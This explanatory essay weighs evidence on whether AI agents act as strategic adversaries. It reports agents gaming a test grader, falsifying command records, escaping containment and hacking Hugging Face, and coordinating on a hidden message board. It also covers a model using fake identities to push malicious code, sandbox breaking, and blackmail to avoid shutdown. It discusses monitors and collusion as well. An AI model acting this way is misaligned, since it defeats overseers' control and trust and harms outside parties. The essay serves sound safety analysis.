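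On a single pass/fail task, more mistakes lower error-incoherence, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee the rise that Hägele and colleagues found. This helps to answer a critic who argued that the finding about length is trivial because harder tasks naturally bring more mistakes.

The coding measure applies this squared-error calculation to each automatic test. The main measure for multiple-choice questions is a related one based on the probability a model assigns to each option. The squared-error version showed similar patterns on those questions.

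### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The blogger RobertM sharply criticized the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagined a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, nearly the same as the model in the last row of the table, and asked why its high score should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent.

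RobertM similarly objected that the smallest models in the synthetic task made consistent errors because they lacked the ability to do better, so their errors aren't evidence of what a model is inclined to do. A pupil who always forgets to carry the one gets sums wrong in a consistent direction without wanting the wrong answer. So neither a low score nor a high one establishes whether a model has a goal.

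He also accused the paper of selective emphasis. Google's larger Gemma 3 models, for instance, made more consistent errors than the smaller ones on four of the five groups of questions. He first wrote that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but softened the claim after another reader objected.

One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", although the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence". The researchers accepted that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and one apologised for a blog post that the team had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence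 "inconsistent".

They kept their main argument. One author replied that RobertM's imaginary model would be much preferable to a consistent one, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to line up across copies or over time. The same author said that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would reliably cause an outcome nobody wanted.

The first reply seems right about bad behaviour that follows no consistent goal. Such behaviour can't easily add up to a campaign, and random audits measure it well. The reply about schemers holds only if the test includes the situation in which the model schemes. A model that behaves perfectly whenever researchers test it has no error to divide into bias and variance. A schemer might also have good reason to be unpredictable. A clerk who steals on random days is harder to catch than one who steals every Friday, and another commenter noted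 that the best strategy in many games is partly random. The formula would count that randomness as variance even if it helped the schemer avoid detection.

They also disagreed about extrapolation. The author trusted measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends found in small models have often held in much larger ones. That is a good general argument, and it has worked well for predicting overall performance. It helps less here because the trend with model size is mixed, which leaves little to extrapolate. The trend with length is a better candidate, but nobody has established what causes it.

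### Two other readings of the same data

A second critic suggested that the format of the questions could explain why longer reasoning produces more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument may support several. In a chemistry question, for example, a rule of thumb might lead to option B, while a mistake at any step of a six-step calculation could lead to A, C or D. If so, the correlation that Hägele and colleagues found would still be real, but it would be little evidence of whether long reasoning makes a model pursue its goal less consistently. This objection applies less to the SWE-bench result because a software repair has no list of options, although longer repairs also offer more chances for error.

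A third critic thought that error-incoherence groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent might read a warning at the start of a long job and forget it by the time it matters. It might never look for the warning, even though asking its user one question would have revealed it. Or it might consider the warning and still do the harmful thing, because its training gave it the wrong priorities.

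The same critic proposed a way to separate these causes. Researchers could rerun the failures with the warning restated just before the harmful step, then rerun the remaining failures with an explicit way to ask for more information. Any harm that remained after both changes would probably come from wrong priorities. The critic expected most of the measured incoherence to come from lost warnings, but had not run the experiment.

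The test would be worth running because better memory and a habit of checking would fix an agent that loses or misses warnings, so nobody would need to treat it as an opponent. Only wrong priorities raise the question of an adversary, and a few failures caused by them could go unnoticed among many caused by ordinary forgetting.

### When the training objective is wrong

Hägele and colleagues attach an important condition to their forecast. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believed their tasks had very little of the second gap, since the target was a correct answer or a working repair.

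As models improve, variance and the gap between behaviour and the training objective should both shrink, but a badly chosen objective won't improve by itself. Suppose a company trains an agent to close customer complaints when it wants them resolved. A weak agent closes some, loses others and resolves a few by accident. A much better agent closes all of them, resolved or not. Its errors are highly consistent because it got better at what its developer rewarded.

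The forecast that future failures will look like industrial accidents therefore applies only to goals that nobody trained the AI to pursue. Hägele and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They say that the coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem, and conclude that reward hacking and poorly specified goals deserve relatively more attention.

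This condition removes much of the reassurance for anyone deciding how to guard against agents. If rewards for finishing tasks teach an agent to reliably work around barriers, it will consistently oppose those safeguards, even if it has no other aim.

### Evidence for consistent preferences

Errors on exam questions are only indirect evidence about goals. Other researchers have given models choices and checked whether their answers were consistent. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property.

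They then looked for a utility function, meaning a set of scores for the outcomes that would explain the choices. Because models don't always choose the same way, each outcome x had an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model's probability of choosing x over y was

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal average scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap between the scores grows. If a model's choices were a jumble, no set of scores would predict them well.

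The scores fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits. A model that chose by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

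Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, though Mazeika and colleagues did not claim that present models actively resist such changes. Contrary to what people who fear a takeover might expect, larger models also tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

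These results are better evidence of consistent aims than anything in the hot mess paper, but they mostly show what models choose in one-line hypothetical questions. The format also hides the preferential gaps that Thornley's argument relied on, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" has no direct way to express one. If it switches between the two answers, it may have a preferential gap or may just be indifferent.

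Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can also say it is indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 opinion-survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

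This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a model's values from a questionnaire. It is less serious for the narrower claim that forced choices form a consistent order, because Mazeika and colleagues had varied the wording, labels and language of their questions, and the order held up.

### Newer models and realistic settings

Several studies from 2026 tested the preferences more strictly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved A over B, so A's win rate should never fall as A improves.

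On average, 59.5% of these seven-step sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 80.1% when it could reason first. The models could identify the better versions, ranking them correctly 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons. Larger models did not consistently do better. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models with reasoning switched on, the mid-sized Mini passed 74.3% of the sequences and the full-sized model 58.6%. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 sizes, especially the smallest, but it lowered the score of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

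The test is strict because one small dip in win rate fails a whole sequence. If the six steps were independent, a model that got each one right about 92% of the time would pass only about 60% of sequences. But a model that ignored the improvements would also pass, because its win rate would never fall, and Opus 4.6's results were notably flat. The pass rate is therefore a rough guide at best, but it counts against the idea that consistent values simply emerge as models get larger.

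For safeguards, it matters more whether preferences stay the same when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one task as in another.

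Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be guessing what its user wants to hear rather than changing its own preferences. Either way, a developer who checked for this preference only with a plain question would have missed it.

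Other studies found more stability. According to *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the wording of a prompt moderately affects the values models report but hardly affects the decisions they make based on values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found a "crystallized value core" in the advanced ones.

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. When outcomes are very different, models rank them in much the same order in almost every setting, so they nearly always put saving a life above receiving a little money. Their finer trade-offs depend on the setting, and these are mostly what an agent faces at work, such as whether to finish a job on time by using a password without permission. A developer can't safely predict that choice from a list of the model's preferences.

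### Goals that last for one task

How firmly a model holds a goal during a single job is a separate question, and researchers are still working out how to measure it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. In its test, a language-model agent had to reach a given square in a grid. The agent had a rough internal map of its position and the target, and its moves broadly fitted that map.

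*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for the goal itself. While a model writes code, parts of its network encode the next sub-goal. Transferring that encoding could make the model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language, so the encoding represented more than a particular string of words. The researchers could also translate it into a plain description, and the same technique revealed a misaligned model's intentions.

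This fits poorly with Archer and Suhendra's view that a language model only extends plots. A plot extender could have such an encoding, but the encoding shows that part of the plot exists inside the model before the model writes it. Defenders could also monitor the encoding, at least until models learn to evade this kind of probe. But the goals are small, and the model moves on to another as soon as it completes one.

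Separate copies may also arrive at the same goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five AI models choose their own goals in a learning exercise. People explored and differed from one another. Most of the models either found a single solution and stuck with it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models get larger. These findings are some evidence that separate AIs could be unified by behaving alike, though a learning exercise is very different from a coordinated attack.

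Persistence looks weaker. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents jobs with a fixed quota, such as collecting a certain number of valid items from a store of software. The agents could handle the individual steps, but they often stopped early, submitted duplicates or said they had finished when they hadn't.

Cai and colleagues then had the software around the model keep a list of the remaining work. In one type of job, the list raised agents' success rate from 0% with standard software to between 25% and 50%. An agent's persistence therefore depends partly on software that any customer can change. A developer who tests only the model could underestimate how long the finished agent will keep pursuing a goal.

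## Have AI agents behaved like adversaries? Incidents and tests

The agents that Cai and colleagues tested often gave up before finishing the job. In July 2026, by contrast, hundreds of agents at OpenAI kept working for days on test questions that had no answer, and broke into another company's computers to look for a way to pass.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and return a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI said in a technical report that it had turned off the filters that normally block this kind of work because it wanted to know the full ability of two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never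 meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no access to the internet.

The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in software that the test environment relied on. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that the intruders were probably its own agents. OpenAI had missed some earlier hints. On 27 June its staff had traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were passing each other notes, and had decided not to stop the run.

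The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

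Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to exploit gave no way in. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a grader would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag another way. OpenAI used no such grader, but the agents spent the following days trying to fool one, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the supposed grader worked.

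So these agents cheated despite the prospect of an audit, and that prospect led them to attack the audit as well. Some tried to replace the program they had to break into with an easier one, and others looked for ways to tamper with the grading. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found only small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

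The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few had doubts about the ethics, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third proposed on the board that it email a real researcher to ask for access to some data, but a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. Only three to six transcripts show an agent considering whether to tell a human what was going on, and no agent did so.

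METR's figures are approximate. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI also set the period under study, agreed on the questions with METR beforehand and could redact confidential details. The main events are much less doubtful, because Hugging Face had detected the intruder before OpenAI had identified it.

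### What OpenAI blames

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence and communication between agents, and it found the beginnings of all three in training.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate software by comparing its own version's output with the output of a hidden original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. This is roughly what one would expect if a model rewarded for finishing tasks learns to treat restrictions as problems to get around.

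Persistence made things worse because so many tasks were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board, and so to take part in the same forbidden activity. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, longer reasoning went with errors that were less consistent. The two results are compatible, since Hägele's models answered questions alone and OpenAI's agents could read one another's notes.

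OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the models carried this habit over to situations where they had not been given the tool, and that training then rewarded them for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during one training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept apart, rose sharply.

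OpenAI also says the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the agents' behavior. In preliminary experiments, agents running with a product's standard software and instructions attacked outside systems less than 1% as often as they had with the plainer research set-up. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recordings OpenAI gave it.

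This is decent evidence that ordinary customers did not face the same risk in July, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an adversary. OpenAI tested the reviewer on recordings of agents that had never had to get past it, and those agents had tried hard to deceive a grader they only imagined. OpenAI also ran its most capable models without these safeguards.

### Fake identities in a British test

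The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the attempts, an agent targeted real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

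In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

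AISI had made this easier than it should have been. It had given the agents internet access on purpose, turned off the usual filters and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in some of the prompts also made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. But the mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer environment in which it worked) or attack AISI's own systems.

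Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model could be defended on the grounds that it thought everyone it met was part of the exercise. The researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies gave similar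 results, though Mythos 5's were the most pronounced.

The targets in the replays were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even if its reasons were bad. But it had used the same kind of reasoning in July, when the conclusion was false. Outsiders have little protection if a model decides that its targets are simulated whenever that belief would permit its next step. The replays also show that a developer learns little by asking a model whether an action would be wrong.

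### How often it happens

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

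A company can't predict how an agent will behave in ordinary work from either the very low rate in Anthropic's search (four in 481 million) or the very high rate in AISI's challenge (nine in 43). Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI's challenge gave it many. Anthropic's search may also have missed some cases, since an earlier, smaller search overlooked a whole set of transcripts that included one of the four incidents.

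The failures of oversight differed too. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's went online by accident and AISI's had permission to be online. In every case, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

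Repeating the same test is a better way to tell whether the problem is getting worse. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

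A twelvefold drop within a few months supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that this is an engineering problem. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of their training or because they more often recognise a test. A rate of 3.1% is also still high for an agent that does many jobs. If each of 100 jobs gave the agent the same opportunity to misbehave, and its choices were independent, it would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.969^100) of doing so at least once.

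### Blackmail at a fictional company

Until 2026 most of the evidence came from staged experiments, and the most famous were Anthropic's. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company and let them write to anyone. In the best-known version, the model reads emails showing that an executive will shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with another system, and that the same executive is having an affair.

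Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic varied the scenario and found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Without either, the models almost never misbehaved. Explicitly instructing them against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

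Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. The company had placed the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and ruled out most of the gentler options. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case in actual use.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, criticised this style of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those researchers had memorable anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, but closer study suggested that much of the apes' signing copied their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar weaknesses, because researchers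 rely on striking examples, often lack control conditions or a clear hypothesis, and describe models as though they had minds.

The complaint about controls is slightly unfair to the blackmail study, which had some. The complaint about artificial stories was strong in 2025 but is much weaker now, because nobody wrote fake identities into AISI's challenge or a message board into OpenAI's test. The warning about anecdotes applies to the new incidents as much as to the old experiments. For example, an AI picked METR's most vivid quotations from more than a thousand transcripts. AISI's replays come closer to what the critics wanted, because the researchers could change one fact about the target and count the attacks again.

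### Scores against the five components

The cases differ a good deal on each component of a strategic adversary.

| Component | Hugging Face break-in | AISI incident | Weakened sandbox | Blackmail experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary aims | Clear but narrow: to pass by cheating | Clear but narrow: to solve the challenge at outsiders' expense | Partial: to finish the job despite the limits | Partial: the story supplied the conflict |
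| Persistence | Days, with handovers between agents | Sustained, with a change of tactics after a challenge | Not measured | One short episode |
| Unity | High but erratic | Slight | Not tested | None |
| Model of the defences | Detailed, and wrong on the central point | Good grasp of how human reviewers decide | Enough to get round a limit | Read from the emails |
| Capability | High: got past two companies' defences | Moderate: a careful reviewer stopped it | Little needed | Little needed |

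The Hugging Face agents come closest to behaving like adversaries. They most clearly lack an aim that outlasts the test, but they did want more than a flag. METR had an AI classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the agents were gathering resources with no definite use in mind, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted capable systems would.

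They fit the prediction about self-preservation much less well. Agents often volunteered when the board's research needed one of them to try something that would probably ruin its own task or end its run. One coordinator approved such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". Another agent noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, then reasoned that its sacrifice would help many others and seems to have gone ahead. Most of the volunteers thought they had already failed their own task, so they had little to lose. Still, threatening to switch off an agent like this may not deter it at all, even though switching it off may be easy.

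The agents' understanding of the defences also had odd gaps. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, at least one mistook the lockout for an overload and decided to wait for the server to recover. A human intruder would probably have realised that the defenders had noticed the intrusion.

The activity persisted without depending on any one agent's memory. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the research. OpenAI found that on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different OpenAI model came across material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. No plan had survived, but the leftover material let them continue. A defender who stops every running agent therefore still has to find out what they stored.

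### Whether the agents went rogue

The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward doesn't think the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face behaved like an adversary. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the system had basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, partly disagreed in the same article. He accepted that the model had not developed malicious goals of its own. But he thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

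Later evidence favors Hobbhahn's side of the argument about instructions. Woodward spoke on 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The agents were instructed to use one specific flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, and METR later found that they discussed this rule at length before working around it. Woodward is still right that their goal came from the test.

Archer and Suhendra go further and count neither the blackmail nor the break-in as evidence of rogue AI. Some of METR's evidence fits their theory that language models are "plot extenders". Agents that found the board often joined a project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task, and one reasoned that it should simply obey the collective. In these cases, the board looks like a plot that each newcomer continued. The agent that refused to join and the one that vetoed the email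 fit the theory less well.

The theory changes little for a defender, though. Hugging Face had to find the intruders, shut them out and replace its stolen credentials, whether or not the intruders could reflect on their purposes.

The safety researcher Alex Mallen argued in July 2026 that misalignment of this kind could still threaten human control. The behavior of OpenAI's agents suggests one way this could happen. The agents tried to get a high score, and when they could not earn one, they targeted the grader, the records and the computers that held information about both. People decide what counts as a good score, and they can change it or stop the test. A much more capable system with the same narrow aim would have a reason to take that power from them, even if it was not hostile to them and did not value its own survival.

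This argument holds only if a system cares enough about its score to make a large and risky effort. The July agents show that such an interest can sustain several days of hacking, but not that it could sustain a long campaign. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no further use for control once it has passed. Mallen's conclusion is therefore more worrying when applied to agents with open-ended jobs, where the scoring never stops, than to agents with a task that ends.

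### Joint action without a joint plan

The events of July show how far thousands of copies of a model can act together, although sceptics have a good case that the copies are not one actor.

The most obvious reason is that the agents could talk to each other. One agent with "PHASEONE" in its name sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents developed rules for who could change shared files and how others could veto a change, and later a way of signing messages to prove who had written them. When one of them found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds stopped what they were doing, and more than 90% of the board's established members joined in.

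The coordination was often poor. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. Several seem to have crashed themselves in experiments. The agents never found the universal cheat they were seeking against their imaginary grader. METR couldn't tell how much of the cooperation helped and how much was a distraction.

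Unlike a human gang, the agents needed little to bring them together. They seldom bargained, and METR noticed no free-riding. New arrivals understood messages so terse that the investigators could hardly follow them, perhaps because the reader and the writer were usually copies of the same model. About 95% of the agents were instances of the research model. Two of them also appear to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox, a few hours apart. Copies of one model seem able to combine far more easily than the strangers in Wentworth and Lorell's example of markets.

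Agents can cooperate without direct contact. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering help to others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used this information. AISI lists this among the four most significant behaviours it saw.

Separate models may also fail together without exchanging anything. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, 10% get past both, so the second monitor adds nothing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes.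 Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

This is a problem for any plan in which AI oversees AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to have simpler systems watch more capable ones. It may also have affected METR's investigation. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote up an agent's malicious code submission, it left out that the submission was plainly deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated how bad the submission was. The investigators saw no sign that either had lied, and a shared blind spot could explain both responses.

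Experiments on collusion between AI agents have had mixed results. Sumeet Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, found that most of the models they tested were poor at hiding messages from an overseer, though GPT-4 was clearly better than the rest. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they had no way to send each other messages. A regulator could not have stopped them by cutting off a communication channel, as OpenAI could have done with the message board.

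## Would there be enough warning to build safeguards in time?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell short of being full strategic adversaries, mainly because their aims did not outlast the test. Someone could reasonably wait for stronger evidence before building stronger safeguards, but waiting works only if the evidence arrives while there is still time to build them.

### When waiting is safe

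Waiting is safe when

A + B ≤ W

where A is the time people need to agree on a safeguard, B is the time they need to build and test it, and W is the time between a warning that they recognise and the moment they need the safeguard. A and B together make up the lead time.

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a safeguard takes one year to agree on and four years to build. People would finish it 10 years early if they had 15 years' warning, but would be without it for 2 years if they had only 3 years' warning.

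| Years to agree | Years to build | Years of warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 10 years to spare |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 years too late |
| 1 | 2, after 2 years' work in advance | 3 | Just in time |
| 0, with agreement in advance | 4 | 3 | 1 year too late |

Early work therefore doesn't have to produce a finished safeguard. In this example, two years of building in advance would close the gap, while reaching agreement in advance would close only half of it.

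W starts when people recognise the warning, which may be long after the first evidence. If evidence appears five years before the danger and experts spend the first two arguing about it, W is three years.

Nobody knows how many years of warning there will be, and using an average can mislead. Suppose a safeguard takes 5 years to build, and 15 years and 3 years of warning are equally likely. The average is 9 years, which would be enough, but there is still an even chance that the safeguard will be two years late.

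### How long safeguards have taken

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that most secure internet traffic now relies on. No such machine existed yet when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers in December 2016 for replacements that would resist one. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. If the US government meets its 2035 target for moving its own systems, this safeguard will have taken nearly eight years to agree on and about eleven more to install.

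NIST spent much of the eight years letting people attack the candidates. One of them, SIKE, went unbroken for more than four years. Then, in 2022, two researchers in Belgium found an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had hurried, SIKE could have been in use before anyone found the flaw.

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the question of when to start to a comparison now known as Mosca's inequality. An organisation has a problem if

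x + y > z

where x is how many years its data must stay secret, y is how many years it needs to change its encryption, and z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. The x is there because a spy can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to change its systems, and the quantum computer arrives in 15. The sum is 18, so the hospital is three years late. Records that it encrypts the old way between years 5 and 8 will become readable while they still need to be secret.

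Mosca's inequality makes the same comparison as the condition for waiting, but it adds x, the time data must stay secret, and counts time from today. AI has a rough counterpart to x, because some of what people expose now will still help an adversary later. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights will still have them later. Published defences can also help later models. OpenAI's agents read the published paper about their own test and used it to guess how a grader would catch them, so anyone who publishes the details of a defence should expect later models to be able to use them.

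Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers had a large advantage over people preparing for hostile AI. Shor had shown them which calculation the future machine would perform, so they could check a defence against it decades in advance, and nobody had to argue about whether the warning was real.

Agreement can be slow even after an opponent has beaten the existing safeguard. Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War that year, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, with some of the work at a site they had visited regularly. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform that officials planned to finish in two years. The agency's board approved stronger inspection rules in May 1997, and each country could then choose whether to accept them.

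People can build safeguards very quickly if they have done most of the work beforehand. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Researchers had already worked on mRNA technology for decades and on vaccines against related coronaviruses for years.

Three cases are too few for a reliable average, but a five-year lead time doesn't look pessimistic for a safeguard that many organisations have to adopt. The vaccine shows how early work can shorten that time.

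### How fast AI is taking over AI research

Warning time will probably be short if AI soon does most AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

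A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, chat messages and documents for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

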